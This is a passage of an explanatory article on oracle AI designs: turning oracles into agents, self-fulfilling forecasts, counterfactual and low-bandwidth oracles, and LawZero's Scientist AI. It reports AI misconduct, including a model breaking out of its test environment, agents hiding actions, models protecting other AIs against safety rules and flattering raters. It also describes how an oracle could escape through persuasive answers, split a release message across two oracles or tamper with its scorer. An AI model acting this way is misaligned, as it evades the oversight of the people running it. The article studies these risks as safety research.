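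Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can decide to take no outside action, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also covers only capability, and the extra options could make the agent more dangerous.

### Could everyone agree to stop at oracles?

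Steven Byrnes (*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, 2019) accepts that people will be tempted to build agents but thinks this strengthens the case for oracles. He assumes that engineers have already learned to make a capable and honest oracle, then considers whether the world could agree not to build general AI more autonomous than that.

If the oracle were not capable enough, people could ask it how to build a better one, or even a safe agent. Building cautious agents wouldn't end the temptation either, because a less cautious agent would always get more done, so society will have to draw a line somewhere. Byrnes would draw it at oracles, with a rule that artificial general intelligences may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Inspectors might at least be able to verify this, whereas people would argue endlessly over a rule about how cautious an agent must be. He also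 thought a rogue employee would find it harder to turn an oracle into a dangerous agent than to remove a cautious agent's restraints, though he was unsure how much harder.

Byrnes marked the post as low-confidence when he wrote it, and in 2022 he added a note that it contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Readers had already objected that keeping a person formally in charge may make little difference in practice, and that a company improving its system gradually has an incentive to claim that each new version is still too narrow for the rule to apply.

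### A loop that turns an oracle into an agent

The technical barrier that Byrnes hoped for may be very low. A short program is enough to turn an oracle into an agent:

```
goal = "halve traffic in the city centre"
record = empty list

repeat:
    step = oracle(goal, record, "What should be done next?")
    if step is "nothing more": stop
    result = carry_out(step)
    add step and result to record
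```

In each loop, the program sends the oracle the goal, a record of what has happened so far and a request for the next step. It then carries out the reply, which could mean sending an email, placing an order or running code, depending on how somebody has written `carry_out`. The oracle only answers questions. It needn't remember anything or have a goal of its own, because the goal and the record arrive with every question. But the system as a whole pursues a goal over many steps and adjusts when something fails, which makes it an agent.

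Such a system may seek resources even if the oracle has no goals of its own. If the quickest way to halve traffic starts with raising money, the correct answer is "raise money." It could also be to stop the council from cancelling the project. These instrumental goals follow from the goal in the question, so an accurate oracle will report them.

If `carry_out` only displays each step, the system becomes Karnofsky's tool again. He was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but this also makes it easy for somebody else to reconnect them. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's review described routinely writing a program that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. By this logic, a trustworthy oracle would be especially tempting to turn into an agent.

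The oracle might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner already has. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than any human employee at carrying out the plan. The best plan could therefore be to put the AI in charge, and the AI could suggest this without having any ambition.

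All this limits what a company can promise about a model that "only gives advice". To keep the promise, it would have to control what customers do with the answers, and "What should I do next?" is one of the most ordinary questions a customer could ask. The company could refuse to supply tools for acting and look for accounts that send long chains of connected questions, but it can do neither if it has released the model for anyone to download and run. Inspectors enforcing Byrnes's rule would face a similar problem, because they could confirm that an oracle only outputs pixels and still miss a separate program that reads the screen and acts.

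### The evidence by 2026

Since 2024, developers have made chatbots much better at difficult questions by training them to write out long reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct results. These models often try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that good answers require a search, and Branwen's that a system answers better when it can choose how to think. But nearly all of this search takes place inside the computer, and AI systems have proved major theorems without a laboratory.

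Learning from fixed data also went further than Branwen expected in 2016, when he wrote that a tool gives its best guess from the data it has "and that's that". Today's models can answer questions on almost any subject, largely from what they learned by predicting text. Branwen later added that he had been struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. The loop above requires this ability to predict what an agent would do next.

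AI research assistants run a version of that loop. They search the web, read some of the results, work out what is still missing and search again. Those that can only look things up resemble the tool Karnofsky described, with its short list of approved ways to collect data. These assistants are useful, which supports his view, but developers have kept adding to the list. Many assistants can now also run code, log in to websites and fill in forms.

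Branwen's economic prediction has held up best. The leading AI companies all sell agents, for work such as writing software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that agents make business sense because users want them. Companies have released agents while still working out how to make them reliable, despite the conventional wisdom, which Karnofsky had relied on, that nobody should let a computer act in the world until they are very sure it will be helpful. The companies have also gone well past the line Byrnes wanted to draw.

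Drexler's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected developers to build broad abilities by combining specialised systems, but they have had great success with single models that can translate, program and discuss medicine. But developers still do most of the training centrally and then leave the model largely unchanged while people use it, much as he described. It is too early to judge his prediction that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves, because no AI yet gives strategic advice good enough to tempt them to hand those decisions over.

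It is also unclear whether a system that is good enough at answering questions will start to seek resources on its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. Both models were working on tasks that involved taking actions, so these cases reveal little about a system that can only answer. A better test would use a highly capable model trained only for accuracy and never for completing tasks. Companies have little reason to build one, since they can sell a model that both answers questions and completes tasks.

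## Can an oracle's forecasts be kept from fulfilling themselves?

Even an oracle trained only for accuracy could gain from influencing the world, because people who hear a forecast sometimes make it come true. The textbook example is a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank fails. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (2025) explains runs with a model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Suppose a bank's assets will cover every dollar of deposits if the bank holds them to maturity, but only 70 cents per dollar if it has to sell them quickly. As long as enough depositors expect calm, only those who need cash withdraw it, and the bank can pay them. If enough of them expect a run, each does best to withdraw before the others, and their withdrawals cause the run.

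Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank run is and prints the answer. If the printed figure is low, most depositors leave their money in the bank and the probability of a run is 10%. If it is high, many rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 97%. The oracle would be right whether it said "10%" or "97%". Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning they are still correct after people have heard them and reacted. The 97% forecast is also self-fulfilling, because the run would probably not happen without it.

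An oracle that minimises its error has a reason to give the second answer. Let o be the announced probability and p the real one. Score the forecast by the squared difference between o and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected error is then:

p(1 − o)² + (1 − p)o² = (o − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (o − p)² is zero for any correct forecast. The remainder, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the event is. It equals 0.09 when the risk is 10%, but about 0.03 when the risk is 97%. Announcing the run therefore cuts the oracle's expected error by about two-thirds. The oracle gains from this even if it has no wish to harm the bank, because a near-certain run is easier to forecast than an unlikely one.

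Governments reduce this danger by insuring deposits. Depositors who will get their money back anyway have little reason to run, so a frightening forecast loses most of its effect. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed after a run in March 2023, was vulnerable because it relied heavily on uninsured deposits. But few forecasts can be made harmless by insurance, so researchers have also tried to change the oracle.

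### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its true estimate. In the formula above, if p stays the same whatever the oracle says, the oracle can reduce only the term (o − p)², which it does by setting o equal to p. If the announcement changes p, the oracle can also reduce its error by making the event more predictable.

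When a forecast affects the outcome, a false forecast can score better than a true one. Suppose that announcing a risk of o makes the real risk 0.35 + 0.5o. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the oracle exaggerates and announces 100%, the real risk rises only to 85%, but the expected error falls to 0.15.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in some situations, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent unless it is extreme, such as 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events can choose a scoring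 rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the reward for precision then varies so much that a human expert might earn millions of dollars for it near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The same researchers simulated 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast missed the real probabilities by an average distance of 0.1, where the largest possible distance is about 1.4. These were toy worlds, so the figure is weak evidence of how wrong a real oracle would be, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to carefully chosen examples.

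*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate among social scientists about forecasts that affect their own outcomes back at least to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern questioned whether social events could be predicted at all. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. For a single probability, the proof can be drawn in a square, with the announced risk along the bottom and the resulting real risk up the side. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two risks are equal. The curve may touch it several times, however, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one of those points.

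Machine-learning researchers now study this problem as "performative prediction". A lender that expects a borrower to default, for example, may charge more interest and so make default more likely. The field distinguishes stable forecasts, which are self-consistent, from optimal ones, which have the lowest error after allowing for their own effects. In the example with the exaggerated risk, 70% is stable and 100% is optimal.

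The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about this worry, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A company builds a machine that predicts whatever its customers ask about, and people begin to realise that training it to reduce its errors could teach it to manipulate them, even though nobody has given it a goal beyond predicting well. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that attempts to make the world more predictable could be very dangerous even if they never reach a self-consistent forecast.

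More detailed forecasts also give the oracle more ways to influence people. *Predicting perverse donors* suggests that a prediction could lead people to try something nobody had thought of, even though the AI took no action itself. Whether this would happen depends on whether the AI could find such exotic predictions, and on how self-confirming they are compared with ordinary ones. The second is very hard to judge in advance.

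Developers give an oracle an incentive to make its forecasts come true when they publish the forecasts, wait for the outcomes and reward it for matching them. If they instead score it only on past events, its answers can't affect the results, so training never rewards it for influencing anyone.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a safer way to learn from published forecasts. The training procedure treats the latest outcomes as fixed, moves the forecast towards them and repeats. In their version of the bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the first forecast is 50%, the real risk is about 48%, so the next forecast is lower, and the process eventually settles at 10%. If the first forecast is 65%, it climbs to 90%. The oracle no longer picks the forecast that suits its score, but the depositors' fate now depends on where training happened to start. (Consequence-invariant training,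 which never rewards or selects a model for what its answers cause, goes further in removing this kind of feedback.)

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding an oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that people will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit. The oracle writes its answer, o.
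2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure, written E, and might happen 1% of the time.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its task ends. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle on how close it came.

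The reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule and I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score when one happens. The oracle can't change that probability, so it does best by maximising the expected score in the world where its answer stays hidden. If S is minus the squared error, that score is:

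−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

Here Var(F | E) is the variance of F when an erasure happens, a measure of how unpredictable F is, and E[F | E] is F's average value in that case. Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't affect either of them. The oracle can improve only the last term, which it does by answering o = E[F | E], its forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

In the bank example, suppose the risk of a run is 12% if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle no longer gains by answering "97%", because it earns a reward only when depositors never see its answer. The expected squared error of that answer would be about 0.83, compared with 0.11 for an honest "12%". The same reasoning applies to attempts to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to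 release it. But that answer can persuade people only if somebody reads it, and the oracle gets no reward for an answer that is read.

An illustration of the design used 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a published forecast ranged from 0 to 25. Published forecasts partly fulfilled themselves, because a company's actual profit was then 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from forecasts that were kept hidden.

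Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 with no announcement. The counterfactual forecast is then 6. When people read it, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. The self-consistent forecast solves x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. With perfect counterfactual forecasts, every company's published forecast is too low by 30% of its original profit. The experiment confirms that the training target behaves as the mathematics predicts. It can't show whether a superintelligent oracle would be safe, because this network had no way to manipulate anyone except through a formula the researchers wrote.

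The design also doesn't require the oracle to have a goal. Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the design works with a plain sequence predictor that has no reward function.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people can read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", the names of some companies, or every message too short to plausibly be dangerous.

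The reward can depend on what happens after people read the answer. An oracle asked which of 11 stocks will do best next week might score 1 for naming the best, 0.9 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. People can also ask about things that are hard to define. A research funder could give money to the project the oracle recommends and to another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment of "better" can be entirely subjective.

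The oracle's reward must cover only one question at a time. If the oracle also gained from later rewards, it could spread a plan over many answers, each harmless by itself. Its first answer might lead people to ask a particular second question, and so on, until the answers together conveyed something that no single answer could contain.

Two separate oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that all 32 possible five-bit messages are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They consider each half safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the operators can't score either half until they have both, the two oracles could each supply part of a message that gets them released, and both would benefit. The operators can prevent this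 by checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before they run the second, but only if they can check each part of the answer independently.

This design does little about self-fulfilling forecasts. "Will this bank fail within a month?" needs only a one-bit answer, but if people trust the oracle, a "yes" could start a run that makes the bank fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They consider the worst questions those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

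### Locating the incentive in a diagram

The two designs intervene at different points between an oracle's answer and its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* how to find these points by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for each relevant factor, such as the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. It also marks which node the system decides and which it tries to maximise.

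In the simplest case, the system may have an incentive to influence a variable if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward. More complicated diagrams require first removing the arrows that carry information of no use to the decision. To exert that influence, the system also needs a chain of arrows from its decision to the variable. An ordinary oracle scored on published forecasts has both chains, because its answer affects the world and the state of the world determines whether the answer was right.

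A counterfactual oracle never has both chains at once. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to a low-bandwidth oracle.

| Situation | Does the answer affect the world? | Does the world affect the reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes | The oracle can gain by making its forecast come true |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer published | Yes | No, the reward is always zero | The oracle can influence events but gains nothing |
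| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes | The oracle would gain from influencing events but can't |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Yes, through a few permitted answers | Yes | The oracle can still gain, but has few ways to do it |

A diagram like this is only as accurate as the designers' knowledge of the system. If a technician secretly reads the hidden answers, the diagram will lack an arrow that it should have. Everitt and colleagues also assume a perfectly rational system, and a chain of arrows shows only that an incentive is possible. The method is most useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them.

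Like the technician, the automatic scoring system is a weak point. In an online discussion titled *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asks how anybody could secure it against a superintelligence. After an erasure, the oracle still benefits from a high score, so it would gain by tampering with the scorer if it could. Another criticism in the discussion is that the proposal is unclear about how capable an AI it assumes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle only if the scorer and the box are secure, which neither the reward formula nor the diagram can ensure.

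### What hiding answers costs

A counterfactual oracle can learn only about things that people eventually measure. A hospital that asks whether a new treatment works must be willing to test the treatment after an erasure, or the scorer will have no result to compare with the answer. This is impractical when the result takes a long time to arrive. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of asking how to secure a healthy climate 100 years from now. People could follow the advice for a century and then reward the oracle, but that is probably too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime.

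People must also give up some of the answers without reading them. With an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions yield 9,900 readable answers and only 100 that the oracle can learn from. Raising the rate speeds up learning but wastes more answers. A government may need one of the erased answers in an emergency, and officials will then be tempted to look at it.

When an answer is erased, the government will also be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle. If it does this every time, the first oracle may predict as much and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. That world contains a published forecast, so the design no longer rules out self-fulfilling answers. The same could happen if two companies ran counterfactual oracles on the same market without coordinating their erasures, because each oracle would be learning from a world that the other was influencing.

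In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) suggests a version in which no answers have to be withheld. The oracle chooses its answer as if people would always see a blank screen, and its operators then show them the answer. This makes learning harder, because the oracle has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen without any recorded examples. Holtman proposes using records of times when people saw an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would have told them nothing about the current one. This seems reasonable for isolated questions, but it works less well if one answer about the economy affects everything else.

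Despite these drawbacks, a counterfactual oracle could be very useful for speeding up human work. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. One of his examples was choosing a research team to fund. If the answer is erased, the funder promises to pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle names the team it predicts will outperform the others most consistently.

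According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult job themselves. For example, a laboratory could ask for the report its scientists would write after a year's work on a problem. If the oracle's answer is erased, the scientists spend the year and write the report, and the scorer compares it with the oracle's prediction. Otherwise, the laboratory gets the predicted report immediately. The question suits a counterfactual oracle because the outcome can be measured and the laboratory wants to know what would happen without the oracle's answer.

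A long report carries a risk that a single number doesn't. If something went badly wrong during the hidden year, and a hostile person or another AI wrote the report, an accurate oracle would reproduce what they wrote.

### When the answer is about the wrong world

People sometimes need a forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of failing this winter, but engineers will reinforce it if they hear that the risk is 5% or more, which would reduce the chance to 1%. No forecast is self-consistent, because any figure of 5% or above leads to a real risk of 1%, and any lower figure leaves it at 80%. The proof from 1954 doesn't apply because the engineers' reaction jumps at 5% instead of changing smoothly. A counterfactual oracle would answer "80%", the engineers would reinforce the dam, and the forecast would probably turn out wrong. Holtman points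 out that this is how people want warnings to work.

A counterfactual oracle is much less useful for other questions. Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. A counterfactual oracle would tell her what the company's chances would be if nobody read the answer. But she and her investors do read it, so if the company's chances depend on what people believe, the oracle has described a situation she isn't in.

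She could ask for a self-consistent forecast instead, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a forecast of a 10% or 90% chance of success becomes correct once announced. So does a forecast of 80%, but it is unstable, because announcing a slightly different figure would push the company towards one of the other two. Even an oracle that had learned no preference among these numbers would have to announce one, and its choice would help decide what happens to the company.

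### Answering with a set of values

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people fix beforehand. The oracle still influences the founder, but it no longer controls the direction of that influence.

The hard part is defining when a set is correct. Heitzig first considers requiring only that the real probability fall inside the reported set. A set containing just 10% and a set containing just 90% both pass this test, so the oracle would again have to choose. The full range from 0% to 100% also passes, but it is useless.

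The stricter test allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Write f(C) for the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. A founder who hears C might take only part of it seriously, say C′, and act as though the oracle had reported that part. Heitzig requires:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

This means that whichever part of the set the founder acts on, the resulting probability is in the set, and that every value in the set results from acting on some part of it. The oracle therefore can't add values just to be safe. The empty set counts as a part and stands for giving no answer, so the set always includes the baseline, the probability if the oracle says nothing.

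Several sets may pass this test, and the oracle reports the smallest. To find it, a program starts with the baseline and computes what would happen if the oracle reported that value. It adds the result to the set, computes the reaction to every part of the enlarged set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the values approach a limit without reaching it, the program adds the limit too.

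Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists and is never empty. The proof uses a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, which applies because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions it might produce. If the forecast has no effect on events, the answer is a single ordinary probability. The answer covers the whole range from 0% to 100% only if no smaller set passes the test.

If the oracle may report only a continuous range, the answer is often simple. If a higher announced figure never lowers the founder's chances, her chances change smoothly with the figure, and the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to its individual values, then the answer runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly updating. In Heitzig's example, the updates go from a baseline of 40% to 31%, then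 23%, and eventually approach 10%, so the oracle would report "10% to 40%".

That is a usable answer, but it omits the 80% and 90% forecasts, which would also be correct if announced. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that a founder who starts from the baseline would never reach them. A founder deciding how boldly to present her company might still want to know about them. Heitzig's alternative rule includes every self-consistent forecast, which here gives "10% to 90%". This treats all possibilities alike but gives her little information. For the bank, the same rule would have to include both 10% and 97%.

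The answer is also not always a simple range. In Heitzig's full example, the founder finds ambiguity unsettling, which breaks one of the conditions for getting one. The smallest set then covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus isolated values scattered above that. The program can widen such answers into a simpler shape, but this makes them less precise.

A correct set can still cause harm. If a newspaper reported that the risk of a bank run was "between 10% and 97%", many depositors might withdraw their money at once. The real risk would still lie within that range, so the forecast would pass Heitzig's test even if it caused the run. The method only prevents the oracle from choosing the run for its own benefit.

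*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem by separating prediction from the choice of which forecast to announce. In the paper's Scientist AI design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, treating the announcement as an outside intervention on the world. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the surrounding scaffold selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If none is self-consistent, as with the dam, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest.

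For the bank, this would give "10%", which is more useful than "10% to 97%" and much less likely to start a run. But someone has to decide what counts as harm. That is easy when the alternative is a collapsed bank, but harder when the founder's success would put a rival out of business. Heitzig proposes the set-valued rule to replace that judgment, though people would still have to choose between the smallest set and the one that includes every self-consistent forecast.

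Both approaches need reliable estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. The oracle publishes only one answer to each question, so it can check only its estimate for that answer against what happened. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

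## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in the outcome?

Scientist AI is the most developed current version of the oracle idea. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of modern AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it. The design starts from his view of what goes wrong when developers train ordinary chatbots and agents.

During 2026, AI agents under test attacked real computer systems and sometimes hid what they were doing. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post from September 2026, Bengio suggests, as a hypothesis, that the way developers train models explains much of this behaviour. They first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People write to persuade, bargain or protect themselves, so the model also learns patterns that serve those goals. Developers then reward the model for behaviour that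 human raters approve of. Approval is a vague goal, and a model can also achieve it by flattering the raters or hiding things from them.

Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect in the system's answers. It is hard to tell which of the two causes is responsible in a given case. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point to a case where imitation looks more likely. Some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, which does not help with the user's task but resembles the loyalty common in human writing.

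In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed training an AI to explain the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. They wanted it to help scientists, check the actions of other AIs, and eventually help people build more capable AI safely. That paper deliberately contained no equations, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presented the formal safety argument in July 2026.

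*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as having intelligence, a range of possible actions, and preferences about how things turn out. Putting an oracle in a box limits only its actions. LawZero also wants to remove the preferences during training, so that nobody has to contain a superintelligence that already has goals. A program trained to estimate how likely an X-ray is to show a tumour meets this strict standard, but if its designers count missed tumours double, it has a preference.

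### One medical claim in three stages

Suppose a company announces that its new drug slows memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. An independent researcher says it doesn't, and the health ministry asks Scientist AI who is right.

The first stage, contextualisation, happens before training. An ordinary language model learns from the sentence "the drug slows memory loss" by becoming more likely to produce it. Scientist AI would instead learn from a record such as "On 3 March, the company stated that the drug slows memory loss", which is true whether or not the drug works. LawZero calls such a record a communication act, and nearly everything people write would enter the dataset as one. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven mathematical statements would enter as facts. A patient's score on a memory test would be a fact, but the company's interpretation of the scores would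 be a communication act. The claim that the drug works would become a latent variable, something nobody has observed directly and the system must estimate.

In the second stage, the Predictor estimates the probability that the claim is true, given the data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from combining some starting beliefs with the evidence. Some invented numbers show how this works:

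1. One in five drugs of this kind works, so the starting odds are 1 to 4.
2. Companies announce success 90% of the time when a drug works and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. They become 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.
3. The measurements from the trial are eight times as likely if the drug works. The odds become 12 to 4, or 75%.

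If a hundred newspapers then reprint the company's announcement, the probability should hardly change, because they would have reprinted it whether or not it was true. But a model that imitates text would become more likely to repeat the claim each time it appeared.

No computer could do this calculation exactly for everything people can put into words, so the Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate it. On harder questions, a second network called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as "the drug reaches the brain" or "the patients knew who was getting the drug". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over the possibilities. When somebody claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible reasons they said it. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true in subjects where almost all the data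 are things people have said.

The method assumes that the truth is usually a good explanation of what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact about a drug can explain statements by many people in many languages, which is simpler than explaining each statement separately. This is plausible for drugs because measurements also constrain the answer. It is less certain in a field where most of the data are opinions and the experts share a mistake, because the network might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "experts say X". Bengio and colleagues present the assumption as one to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor distinguishes between the two phrases across paraphrases and translations. They do not promise that the Predictor will converge on moral truth.

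In the third stage, the scaffold around the Predictor applies a guardrail to determine whether the ministry may see the 75% figure. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the figure is released and if the system gives no answer. People have to specify the harm, which here might be serious injury to patients who take the drug before anyone has approved it. The guardrail compares the two risks using their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose the risk is 1% without the answer and 1.2% with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.18, so if the threshold is 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the system releases the figure to the ministry.

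LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example that should fail this test. A user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the risk of harm without an answer is 1%, releasing the figure raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

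The guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable for questions about toxins, but withholding the finding that a drug works could lead to deaths, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. The same Predictor also answers the question and estimates the risk, so the guardrail isn't an independent check. If the Predictor underestimates a drug's side effects, it may overrate the drug and also underestimate the risk of giving that answer, so the guardrail may not block it.

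An earlier proposal relied on imitation. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered treating a language model as a predictor and giving it a context whose most likely continuation would be useful, such as the opening of a paper by careful researchers. This resembles asking a counterfactual oracle for the report a laboratory would write after a year's work, and it has the same weakness, since the model might predict a document that a dangerous AI had written. Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitation by answering whether a statement is true instead of predicting what somebody would write about it.

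### Which feedback the training forbids

LawZero relies on contextualisation to deal with imitation and on consequence-invariant training to deal with reward. The training procedure may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or are expected or supposed to cause, once people use them. This restriction applies to the score that training optimises, the rule for adjusting the network and the choice among saved versions.

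| Feedback | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Correcting the Predictor against trial results already in the dataset | Yes |
| Rewarding answers because users like them | No |
| Keeping the saved version whose published forecasts came true most often | No |
| Penalising the Predictor in training because an answer would lead to harm | No |
| Withholding a harmful answer after training, through the guardrail | Yes |
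| Recording later events in a larger dataset for a new training run | Yes |

The ban includes feedback meant to prevent harm. If training penalised answers that lead to injuries, the Predictor could learn to skew its estimates to prevent injuries, and people could no longer trust them. LawZero wants to put the rule against harm in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. The Predictor may still learn to forecast injuries, including those its own answers would cause.

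Developers may find this rule hard to follow, because they normally release a model, see how well it does and keep what works. If LawZero published bank forecasts from two versions and kept the more accurate one, the version that announced a run could easily win, as in the earlier example. The rule excludes such selection even when a person does it by hand.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, Scientist AI doesn't require anyone to hide answers. It learns from a dataset that was complete before training began, so its answers can't affect what it is scored against. But like Heitzig's method, it needs reliable estimates of how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes, which Fornasiere and colleagues also call an open problem.

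Bengio and colleagues also define having no stake in the outcome mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely at the start and differ only in which things happen, swapping them should make no difference to the Predictor. They illustrate this with a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct once announced, so the Predictor could steer the counter without being wrong.

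A Predictor that met the definition would have to treat up and down symmetrically. If it announced 60% when the counter stood at +3, it would have to announce 40% at −3. It therefore couldn't steer the counter towards +10, which would require announcing more than 50% at both points. But it could still always push the counter back towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The real world is less symmetrical than a counter, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out how much protection the definition would give there. They require this symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained Predictor is bound to make some asymmetric errors.

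### The safety bound

Training starts from a network filled with random numbers and involves further randomness along the way, so it could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues want to limit the chance that it produces a dangerous one. They count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, with its guardrail switched on, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use. They then sort all the possible Predictors into bands according to their training error, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the ideal answers. Their main theorem is:

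Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the fraction of random networks that are dangerous before training, in the band where that fraction is highest. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band.

The proof starts from the random networks, where the dangerous fraction in each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it has the same upper bound.

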